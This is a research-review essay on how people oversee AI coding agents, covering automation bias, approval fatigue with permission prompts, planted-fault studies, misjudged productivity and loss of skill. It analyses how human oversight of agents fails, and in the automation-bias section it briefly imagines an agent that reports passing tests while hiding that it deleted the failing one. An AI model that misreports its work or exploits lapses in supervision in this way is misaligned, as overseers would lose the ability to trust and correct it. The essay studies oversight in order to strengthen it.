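Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that operators make most of the decisions about what to do, rather than handing their goals over wholesale to agents. The company analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the person or Claude had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

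This is good evidence against the strongest form of the claim about lost intent, and it agrees with the finding by Kim and colleagues that people do most of the goal-shaping. Knowing the subject also seemed to help people direct the agent. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. The expertise rating was partly based on how precisely someone gave directions, so clear requests may also improve the success rate.

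Choosing a task does not show that the intent behind it is clear, though. The manager decided to build a dashboard, so the analysis would presumably credit him with that decision. If he then accepted the agent's offer to add a regional map, the analysis might credit him with that too. He could make every planning decision in the session without considering the phone calls. Deciding what counts as done comes closest to stating an intent, but the 70% figure combines it with the other planning decisions.

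The average also mixes decisions people made before they saw any output with decisions they made afterwards. Separating the two would help show how often the output shapes the aim. If people set most of the plan in their first message, the output has less room to influence it.

Anthropic judged success by whether the transcript showed that people had done what they set out to do. It says it could not observe whether anyone later used the code. The manager's session would probably count as a success, because he asked for a dashboard, received one and liked it.

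The success rates exclude the 7.7% of sessions (about 31,000) that had "no clear goal". That percentage is a poor measure of unclear intent, because some people in those sessions were probably exploring on purpose, and a clearly worded request for the wrong thing counts as having a goal.

### Finding out what one wants by seeing it

People often can't say what they want until they have seen something they don't want. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed this in people grading language model output. They needed criteria to grade the output, but had to grade some of it before they could put those criteria into words. They also added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output. The study calls this criteria drift, although much of it looks like learning. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) treats it as normal and criticises tools that require users to state all their criteria in advance.

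The manager might look at the green 4%, realise that he still doesn't know whom to phone, and ask for a list of names. Ten minutes of an agent's work would then have clarified his intent more than an hour of planning. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* acknowledges that some developers deliberately leave their requests vague while they explore. A detailed specification at that stage could commit them to the wrong aim.

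But a prototype also directs attention to whatever it contains. A manager who sees a map will probably start thinking about regions, whether or not regions have anything to do with why customers leave. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that when experts and lay users wrote new criteria while reading outputs, some of their earlier themes became less common, possibly because the concrete examples had narrowed their focus. It does not establish how much of the change was a real revision and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs.

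*Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (2026) points out that designers' advice on using prototypes to explore ideas dates from a time when realistic prototypes were expensive. A paper sketch is obviously unfinished, so people don't mind throwing it away. An agent's first attempt has real data and working filters, so the manager may start polishing it before he has asked whether he wants it at all.

Seeing several different prototypes may reduce this risk, though none of these studies tested it with agents. The agent could make a chart, a list of names and a weekly email in one morning. The manager would then need a reason to choose one, such as "I can phone people from this one", and giving that reason would be the first time he had put his aim into words.

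## How operators come to approve without judging

Once an operator has stated an aim, somebody has to check that the agent's work serves it. The operator gets many chances to do this, because agents ask permission for actions, propose plans and hand over finished work. But a check is only useful if the operator forms their own view before agreeing. Researchers who studied automated cockpits found in the 1990s that automation bias can prevent this.

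Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's advice without checking other evidence, or despite evidence against it. Suppose an agent reports that all the tests pass but leaves out that it deleted the one that failed. An operator who doesn't notice makes an omission error. An operator who restarts a server on the agent's advice, even though the monitoring screen shows it running normally, makes a commission error.

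### The flight simulator experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students do a simulated flight task. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, the students had to respond to 100 events. Half the students also had a computer that announced the events and gave instructions for responding. They knew that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

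The computer stayed silent at six of the events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the computer missed 41% of the silent events, while students without it missed 3% of them. Students with the computer also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Skitka's fuller account in *Automation*, a report to NASA, adds that only one student resisted all six wrong instructions and almost a quarter followed every one.

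These students did not overtrust the computer in general. They estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Even so, they relied on it instead of checking the gauges themselves.

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the students without the computer performed better. In the NASA report, though, the students with the computer averaged 88.7 correct responses over all 100 events, against 83.7 for the others. They responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events that the computer handled correctly, and to about 6 fewer of the 12 that it didn't. Following a mostly reliable adviser can therefore raise a person's average while making them much worse at catching its mistakes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the mistakes do.

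The students had no flying experience, but professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

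### Why people stop monitoring

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on these errors, attributes them mainly to how people divide their attention. People catch far fewer automation failures when they have manual tasks to do at the same time than when they only have to monitor. The manual tasks go wrong as soon as people look away, while the automated one nearly always goes well, so people give their attention to the manual tasks.

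Operators are more likely to approve without judging when a system is reliable. Neglecting to check it usually does them no harm, so they have no reason to think they neglected anything. Each lapse without consequences makes the next more likely. People also tend to catch more of an automated system's failures when its reliability visibly varies than when it stays high.

The review finds the same problems in experts and novices, and reports that simple practice doesn't remove them. Expertise helps someone interpret a gauge only once they have looked at it, and an expert has just as many other things to look at. Experienced users have also seen the system be right more often than others have. Some people look at the contradicting evidence without taking it in, so getting them to look isn't always enough.

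### From the cockpit to the permission prompt

Work with agents has all of these conditions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal and oversee the agent at the same time, so they always have a competing task.

Suppose the developer at the climbing gyms has left her permission prompts on. At nine, an agent asks to list the files in a folder, and she reads the request and allows it. A few minutes later it asks to run the tests, then to open a settings file. She can allow each request with one key, but to refuse she has to stop and explain what she wants instead, while the agent waits. By eleven she has approved 40 requests, all harmless. The next request, to run a script that would overwrite the table of bookings, appears in the same box while she is reading another agent's report, and she approves it too.

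This decline in attention is called approval fatigue. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that the prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Some prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had told the agent to stop asking. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not what it would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

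Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of attention to permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

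That drop looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Perhaps they had learned to ignore prompts long before the study, or saw no reason to protect a test environment that wasn't theirs. If the second explanation is right, people would do better with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the test to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

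Salerno and colleagues describe an independent experiment by Yan that points to the same conclusion. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions under several permission systems, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is only weak evidence that they approve without judging, because a perfectly attentive operator would approve 99.9% of requests if 99.9% were harmless. To distinguish that operator from one who never reads the requests, researchers have to plant faults in them or later review what people approved.

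### When careful reading pays

Since almost all requests are harmless, reading them carefully rarely changes anything. Suppose an operator receives 200 requests a day and one in 2,000 is harmful, or about one every ten working days. An operator who skims catches 15% of the harmful requests, roughly the rate in Anthropic's test. One who reads carefully catches 75% but spends 15 more seconds on each request. The careful reader also wrongly suspects 1% of the harmless requests, and each false alarm takes five minutes to investigate.

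Over ten days, careful reading takes 500 minutes, plus 100 minutes for about 20 false alarms, or ten hours in total. On average, it stops 0.6 more harmful actions than skimming would, so the operator has to read more than 3,300 requests carefully to stop one more harmful action. Even when a request looks suspicious, the odds are about 27 to 1 that it is fine.

Whether the ten hours are worthwhile depends on who bears the damage. Suppose a harmful action takes up five hours of the operator's time in repairs and another 25 hours of colleagues' and customers' time. The table compares reading everything carefully with skimming everything. Its last row shows an operator who carefully reads only the 100 requests that delete something, send something or change permissions. Suppose these include nine-tenths of the harmful requests.

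| What the operator reads carefully | Extra time in ten days | Operator's own hours saved from repairs | Everyone's hours saved, operator included |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 requests | 10 hours | 3 | 18 |
| The 100 riskiest | 30 minutes | 2.7 | 16.2 |

An operator who reads everything spends ten hours to save themselves three, so it is reasonable for that operator to skim. But if 100 operators in a company all skim, they let through 60 more harmful actions every ten days. They save 1,000 hours of reading and investigation, while the company and its customers lose 1,800 hours. These averages also assume that all harmful actions do about the same damage, but one leaked customer database could do more than years of deleted folders.

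Reading only the risky requests is far better than reading all or none of them, even for a selfish operator. Many developers say they do something similar. Of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they check more carefully when a request asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% when it is unexpected. But risky requests are hard to recognise. The setup script doesn't look dangerous, and in Anthropic's test most people approved a command that did look dangerous. An operator who means to read one request in twenty carefully has to look at all twenty closely enough to pick it out.

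### What developers say they approve

In the same survey, which allowed more than one answer, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. Nobody tested whether those who said they read carefully would catch a dangerous command.

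Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about the code their agents write and the actions they take. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these 105 people, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so whether someone reviews code carefully is a poor guide to how they treat permission requests. The share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

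One reason may be that developers can examine code after the agent has finished, whereas a permission request interrupts other work and concerns something that hasn't happened yet. The requested action may not change the code at all, as when an agent reads a file of passwords. Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were also more careful about several kinds of risky action, perhaps because the lists gave them something concrete to judge.

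Developers who knew about the dangers were no more careful than those who did not. Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on systems whose failure could injure someone also approved most types of action without close review more often than others did.

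Developers who approve freely may hear about more incidents because they run into more of them, or because they work in companies where agents do more and people talk about it more. So we can't conclude that hearing about incidents makes people careless. The base-rate example suggests another reason the warnings have so little effect. A developer can know that agents have leaked passwords elsewhere and still expect, correctly, that the next request will be harmless.

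Wu and colleagues recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, referrals and a paid research platform, and nearly two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States, so the percentages don't describe developers in general. They also discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, including 251 completed suspiciously fast. This probably removed many careless or fake answers, along with a few honest ones from quick readers.

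All the answers are self-reports, and people may not remember requests they barely looked at. The question also did not separate careless approval from sensible approval. A developer who lets an agent search the web without reading each address may have reasonably decided that searches are safe. Wu and colleagues therefore treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake. Half of respondents also agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, which is harder to excuse.

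Knowledge workers reported something similar in a 2025 survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues cite. The 319 participants described 936 examples of using generative AI in their own work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

The survey can't show that confidence reduces thought. People may feel confident in AI because they use it for easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. Participants also rated their own thinking after the fact, which is hard to do accurately. Most used chatbots, where the user at least reads an answer before acting on it.

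### Deference to finished work

Experiments with planted faults avoid the problem of self-report. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke one of the stated requirements but passed the automatic checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

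Participants handed in the faulty code in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at four or five out of five. As with the silent events in the flight simulator, nothing flagged the fault, so most people missed it, although the full list of requirements was one click away.

More skilled programmers caught more of the faults. Beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. The result is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's review, since even the advanced programmers missed more than 40% of the faults, but it suggests that knowing the subject helps more than knowing the tool.

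In two other tasks the agent's code visibly failed the checks. When a hidden fault came directly after such a failure, participants caught 12 of 24. When one task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. If that holds up in a larger study, a single good result is enough to undo the caution that follows a failure, but these groups are tiny and the tasks differed a lot in difficulty. Participants caught 28% of the faults in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. They may have learned to distrust the checks or become better at the tasks.

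*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people verify an agent's work from the record of its steps. Participants missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display that set out the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

### Stepping in when needed

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with about 750 sessions approve everything automatically twice as often as beginners, which can look like a steady loss of care. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. These figures come from millions of real interactions rather than self-reports.

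Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, monitor it, and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that oversight changes form rather than disappearing.

A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, but one who has turned the prompts off can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions should therefore rise among people who approve automatically, even if they pay no more attention than before, or somewhat less. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing the setting to suit their preferences. And people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the agent enough to keep using it.

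Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom compensate by using more safeguards, such as restricting what an agent can access. In many kinds of work, these developers also approved actions without close review more often. However, 57% of all respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, though the survey can't show how well they watch.

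There is still a fairly strong case that operators who stop approving each step are making a sensible change of strategy, because step-by-step approval seems to protect so little. If people catch about one dangerous command in seven, they lose little by giving up the prompts and gain time they could spend on the agent's plan or its results. Whether they spend it that way is unknown. To find out, researchers could plant the same faults in the sessions of experienced operators, have half of them approve each step and half step in when they choose, and count the faults each group stops.

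Whether operators can rely on interrupting an agent probably depends on how fast the damage happens. An agent that has chosen the wrong approach may work on it for 20 minutes, so an operator who checks now and then has a good chance of stopping it. But an agent can delete a folder in less than a second. Interrupting offers almost no protection against mistakes that fast, so operators who turn off approval prompts need some other safeguard against them.

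Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used an automatic check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones, unless the user or their company has chosen another setting. Many operators will therefore see few permission prompts. But the check screens mainly for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. An agent could have built the climbing gyms' text reminders without being blocked, because the work involved none of these.

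### Deferring on means and deferring on ends

An operator defers on means when they let an agent decide how to reach a goal, such as which command to run or which library to use. They defer on ends when they let the agent decide what the goal is, or whether a new one is worth pursuing. Most permission prompts concern means. An operator who approves all of them without reading may suffer a serious accident, but their goal can stay the same.

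Operators seem to check an agent's goals more closely than its individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the developer requested (51%). Only 34% had intervened because an agent was about to run a risky command. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, two-thirds of respondents were less willing to grant a request that didn't fit the task.

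This is good evidence against the idea that people who click through permission prompts have stopped judging altogether. It also fits the base-rate example, because plans are rarer than commands and more often wrong, so reading them carefully becomes worthwhile much sooner. But operators don't always reject a plan to defend a goal. A developer may reject one because it uses the wrong database, which is a question of means. And the 61% of plans that users accept may include some that serve the request well but the original purpose badly.

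The two kinds of deference also overlap, because a choice of means can settle a question about ends. When the manager of the coffee company asked for a dashboard, his agent might have requested permission to install a mapping library. Approving this seemingly technical request would also settle that the dashboard shows customers on a map, which he never asked for and which doesn't help him decide whom to phone.

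Both errors from the flight simulator can also concern goals. The gym developer made something like a commission error when she accepted the text reminders on an agent's suggestion, although she had noted that morning that members were losing their places. She made something like an omission error when no agent mentioned whether members now got those places and she didn't check.

None of these studies tested whether the habit of approving commands carries over to suggestions like the reminders. It may not, because refusing a permission request holds up work the operator wants, whereas declining an offer of new work delays nothing, since the agent has already finished what it was asked to do. But an operator who accepts the wrong offer is less likely to be corrected afterwards than one who approves the wrong command. If an agent deletes the bookings, the developer will hear about it from angry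 members within a day. The text reminders work well, so she may never have a reason to ask whether she should have built them.

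## Why operators misjudge results and lose the ability to correct them

A developer who accepts the wrong offer can still discover the mistake later, when she looks at how the work turned out. This is the learning step of supervision, and the last chance to catch goal drift before it affects the next plan. The gym developer would need an accurate picture of the results, including whether members now get the places they book, enough understanding of what her agents built to work out why the complaints continue, and enough skill to tell a good repair from a bad one. Working through agents can weaken all three.

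### Felt and measured progress

The best evidence that people misjudge their progress with AI comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took two hours on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

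The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut that time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The models were much weaker than today's, and the developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to unfamiliar code or small new projects. The estimate was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from a 2% to a 39% slowdown. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, calculated that if such trials vary as much as those in medicine and economics, a repeat could find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI.

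The misjudgment is harder to dismiss because the developers weren't simply bad at estimating time. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. They may have misjudged AI's effect because nobody did the same task both with and without it, and a 19% difference is hard to notice among tasks that range from minutes to hours. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work can feel shorter even when it takes longer.

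Screen recordings from the METR study showed that developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They were also idle somewhat more. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalled often looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished, but said this happened much less during the trial.

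METR began a second trial in August 2025 but could not reliably measure how much AI sped developers up. Its February report (METR, 2026) covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. Many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true speedup was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to find people willing to work without AI.

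Some developers could no longer say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent ran. Similarly, an operator who spends an afternoon running five agents on overlapping tasks knows the total hours but can't easily say how many went to each task.

By late 2026 there is little doubt that agents make people faster at many well-defined tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. The pilot compared two models, so the gain over working without AI may well be larger. In a separate assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*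 (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Operators can work faster without making equal progress towards their goals. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median answers to three questions about how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't important to the project.

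METR separates gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value. Suppose an operator used to spend an eight-hour day on one important task. With agents, the task takes four hours, and the operator uses the other four to build dashboards. The dashboards would have taken 20 hours by hand but are worth only as much as two hours of the important task done by hand. The operator is now twice as fast at the old task, and in eight hours does work that would have taken 28 by hand, or 3.5 times as much. But the day's work is worth only 1.25 times as much as before, equal to ten hours of the important task done by hand instead of eight.

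The survey is also somewhat reassuring, because many respondents evidently could tell speed from value when a question separated the two. But they may still have overestimated their gains in both. METR staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could see public results from two of these respondents and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

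Company records show a similar gap between activity and results. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms and found that adopting agents raised lines of code written by 30%. The number of tasks and projects that firms finished did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. App downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. Downloads measure demand more directly than releases do, although they may also have lagged because more apps were competing for the same users.

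METR knows of no study besides its 2025 trial that compared people's perceived productivity with their measured productivity using the same metric. So we can't say whether operators in late 2026 still overestimate their speed, though they may do so less now that agents do save time. They probably find the value of their work harder to judge than their speed, because a finished feature is visible at once but its usefulness may take weeks to show.

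### Is starting agents compulsive?

If working with agents feels productive whatever it achieves, some people may keep starting agents for that feeling. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, described something like this in *Agent Psychosis* (2026). After discovering Claude Code, he spent two months prompting it excessively, lost sleep, and built many tools he hardly used. He realised only later that being able to build something did not mean he wanted it. His account comes closer than most to meeting both conditions for human goal drift, because his way of working led him to the extra projects and he did not endorse them afterwards.

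Other accounts are harder to interpret. Garry Tan, chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said in March 2026 that he was sleeping about four hours a night while working with agents, but he sounded pleased. Quentin Anthony, a developer in METR's 2025 trial, compared a language model to a button with a small chance of solving the whole problem. He enjoyed pressing it again and again more than doing the hard work himself.

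People often compare prompting an AI agent to playing a slot machine, which gives what psychologists call variable reward. In experiments by B. F. Skinner and his colleagues, an animal on a fixed schedule might receive food after every tenth response. On a variable schedule, food also came after ten responses on average, but it might follow the second or the twenty-fifth. Animals on variable schedules responded quickly, with few pauses, and kept going for a long time after the food stopped. They were used to long runs without food, so one more failure gave them little reason to quit. A prompt likewise takes little effort and may produce a working feature, a near miss or nothing useful.

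People may keep prompting an agent because its unpredictable results grip them, as a slot machine's do, or simply because they find it useful. The second explanation is plausible because an agent, unlike a slot machine, doesn't take more from its users than it gives them. As agents become more reliable, people should find them less gripping if unpredictability is the attraction, but use them more if usefulness is.

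There is little evidence beyond anecdote. Developers turned down paid work in METR's second trial rather than do half of it without AI. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report that 35% of participants in an early pilot used AI despite being in the group that wasn't allowed to. About a quarter still did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings.

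None of this shows compulsion. Most people would also refuse to give up their washing machine, and participants paid a fixed fee have an ordinary reason to finish quickly. Researchers could test for compulsion better by asking operators each morning when they intend to stop, recording how often they continue past that time, and asking them the next day whether they are glad they did. Until somebody runs such a study, the slot machine comparison describes how some people feel about agents but doesn't establish why they keep using them.

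### Losing track of what was built

An operator who does look back may find that they no longer understand the work. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) examined what software practitioners say about this loss of understanding, known as cognitive debt. They searched Google and several publishing platforms between May and September 2026, followed references, and used a language model to find more sources. Of the 135 candidates, 76 met their relevance and quality criteria, including 58 articles by practitioners and 11 sources from companies or vendors. They grouped the statements from these 76 sources into themes.

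Practitioners blamed several things for the loss. Agents produce code faster than people can understand it, and polished code looks as if somebody has already thought it through. Colleagues used to learn about each other's work by discussing it in code review, but reviewers with too much to read now check only whether the code runs. Deadlines make this worse because people can accept code in seconds but need much longer to understand it.

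The reported consequences often appear only when something has to change. One source described a ten-minute repair that becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Others described engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, and teams in which a few people hold most of the knowledge. Tavantzis and colleagues suspect that a vicious circle may also develop, in which people who no longer understand the system can't evaluate an agent's decisions and so rely on the agent even more.

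Most of the remedies proposed in the sources are familiar. Teams can keep changes small enough to review, record why they made a decision, and require someone to explain new code before it goes into use. They can also rebuild understanding by working in pairs or walking colleagues through the code. The review does not test whether any of these remedies works.

The review also can't show how common cognitive debt is, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately do not count how often each theme appears. People who lost control of a project are more likely to write about it than people who never read their agents' code and had no trouble. The main search required phrases such as "cognitive debt" or "lack of understanding", so it mostly found people who already saw a problem. Publications peaked in March 2026, a month after Storey's blog post made the term popular. Storey is also one of the researchers,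 and her own posts are among the sources. The review excluded sources that only repeated her position, but her position probably still influenced many of the rest.

A little experimental evidence supports this. Tavantzis and colleagues cite a controlled study by Alakmeh and colleagues in which participants who let AI steer them could complete programming tasks but were significantly worse at explaining what they had done or applying it elsewhere.

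### Supervising without practice

A person who has lost track of a system can study it again if they still have the skill. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation gradually removes that skill. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Because people keep a skill by using it, an operator who has only watched for years may be out of practice when the machine fails, which is also when the task is hardest.

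Bainbridge thought that thinking skills, like manual control skills, decline without practice. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn which methods work by trying them and seeing what happens. She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so they relied on skills that the next generation would have no chance to acquire. Operators of the most reliable systems might therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice.

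Many people who direct coding agents today are in the position of that first generation, since they learned to program before agents existed. In their main experiment, Shen and Tamkin examined what may happen to people who learn with AI. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a random half could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

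People who used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than people who didn't, a difference of about 15 percentage points. They finished the coding task only about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them.

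Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took its code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
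| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. So people could use AI and still learn, as long as they also tried to understand the work. However, the groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked good questions may have been better learners to begin with.

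The experiment tested knowledge of one library a few minutes after people first used it. It can't show whether the difference lasts or whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have, which was Bainbridge's main concern. The assistant was a GPT-4o chatbot, and Anthropic expects agents to have a larger effect because their users can do even less of the work themselves.

Other evidence suggests that the way people use AI makes a large difference. In a puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the team lists for two leading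 competitions, who may use AI in addition to practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that nobody has shown that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments that measure learning are small, and usage logs record what people produce instead of what they learn.

### When tests and explanations are enough

People have always relied on systems they don't fully understand. Tavantzis and colleagues accept this, and say that a gap in one person's knowledge becomes a problem only if nobody else in the team can fill it. Programmers have long used libraries they have never read, but a popular library has maintainers who know how it works and thousands of users who report its faults. Code that an agent has just written may have neither, so when it breaks, the operator may have nobody to ask except another agent.

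Tests can replace a lot of understanding when somebody knows the right answer in advance. Suppose a company has agents translate its payroll program into a newer programming language. It can run both versions on ten years of payslips and compare every figure, so nobody has to read most of the new code. But a test can only check what somebody thought to specify. At the coffee company, a test could confirm the 4% without accounting for the customers who paused.

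Agents' explanations can also help, as they did for the programmers who asked for them in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. An operator can check an explanation of how code works by changing an input and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. An explanation of why somebody wanted the code is much harder to check. One practitioner in the cognitive debt review warned that AI may invent a reason and state it confidently. If the coffee manager asks why the dashboard leaves out pauses, an agent may give a sensible justification for a choice that nobody considered.

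An operator can often judge whether a goal has been met without understanding any code. The gym developer could count, or have an agent count, how many members booked a class but arrived to find it full, and compare the numbers from before and after her day with the agents. This would reveal her mistake better than fully understanding how the text reminders work, so cognitive debt about code probably matters less for goal drift than for maintenance.

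She would still have to decide to count lost places instead of messages sent, and agents are less dependable at that kind of judgment. Newsroom America reports that models in METR's tests were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that training works best where a computer can check success automatically. If the number of lost places didn't fall, she would need to know how the booking process works to decide what to try next. If it did fall, that might be because annoyed members had stopped booking classes. Someone who talks to members at the front desk would probably suspect this sooner than someone who only reads the agents' reports.

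## Ways to keep direction ahead of execution, and the evidence for them

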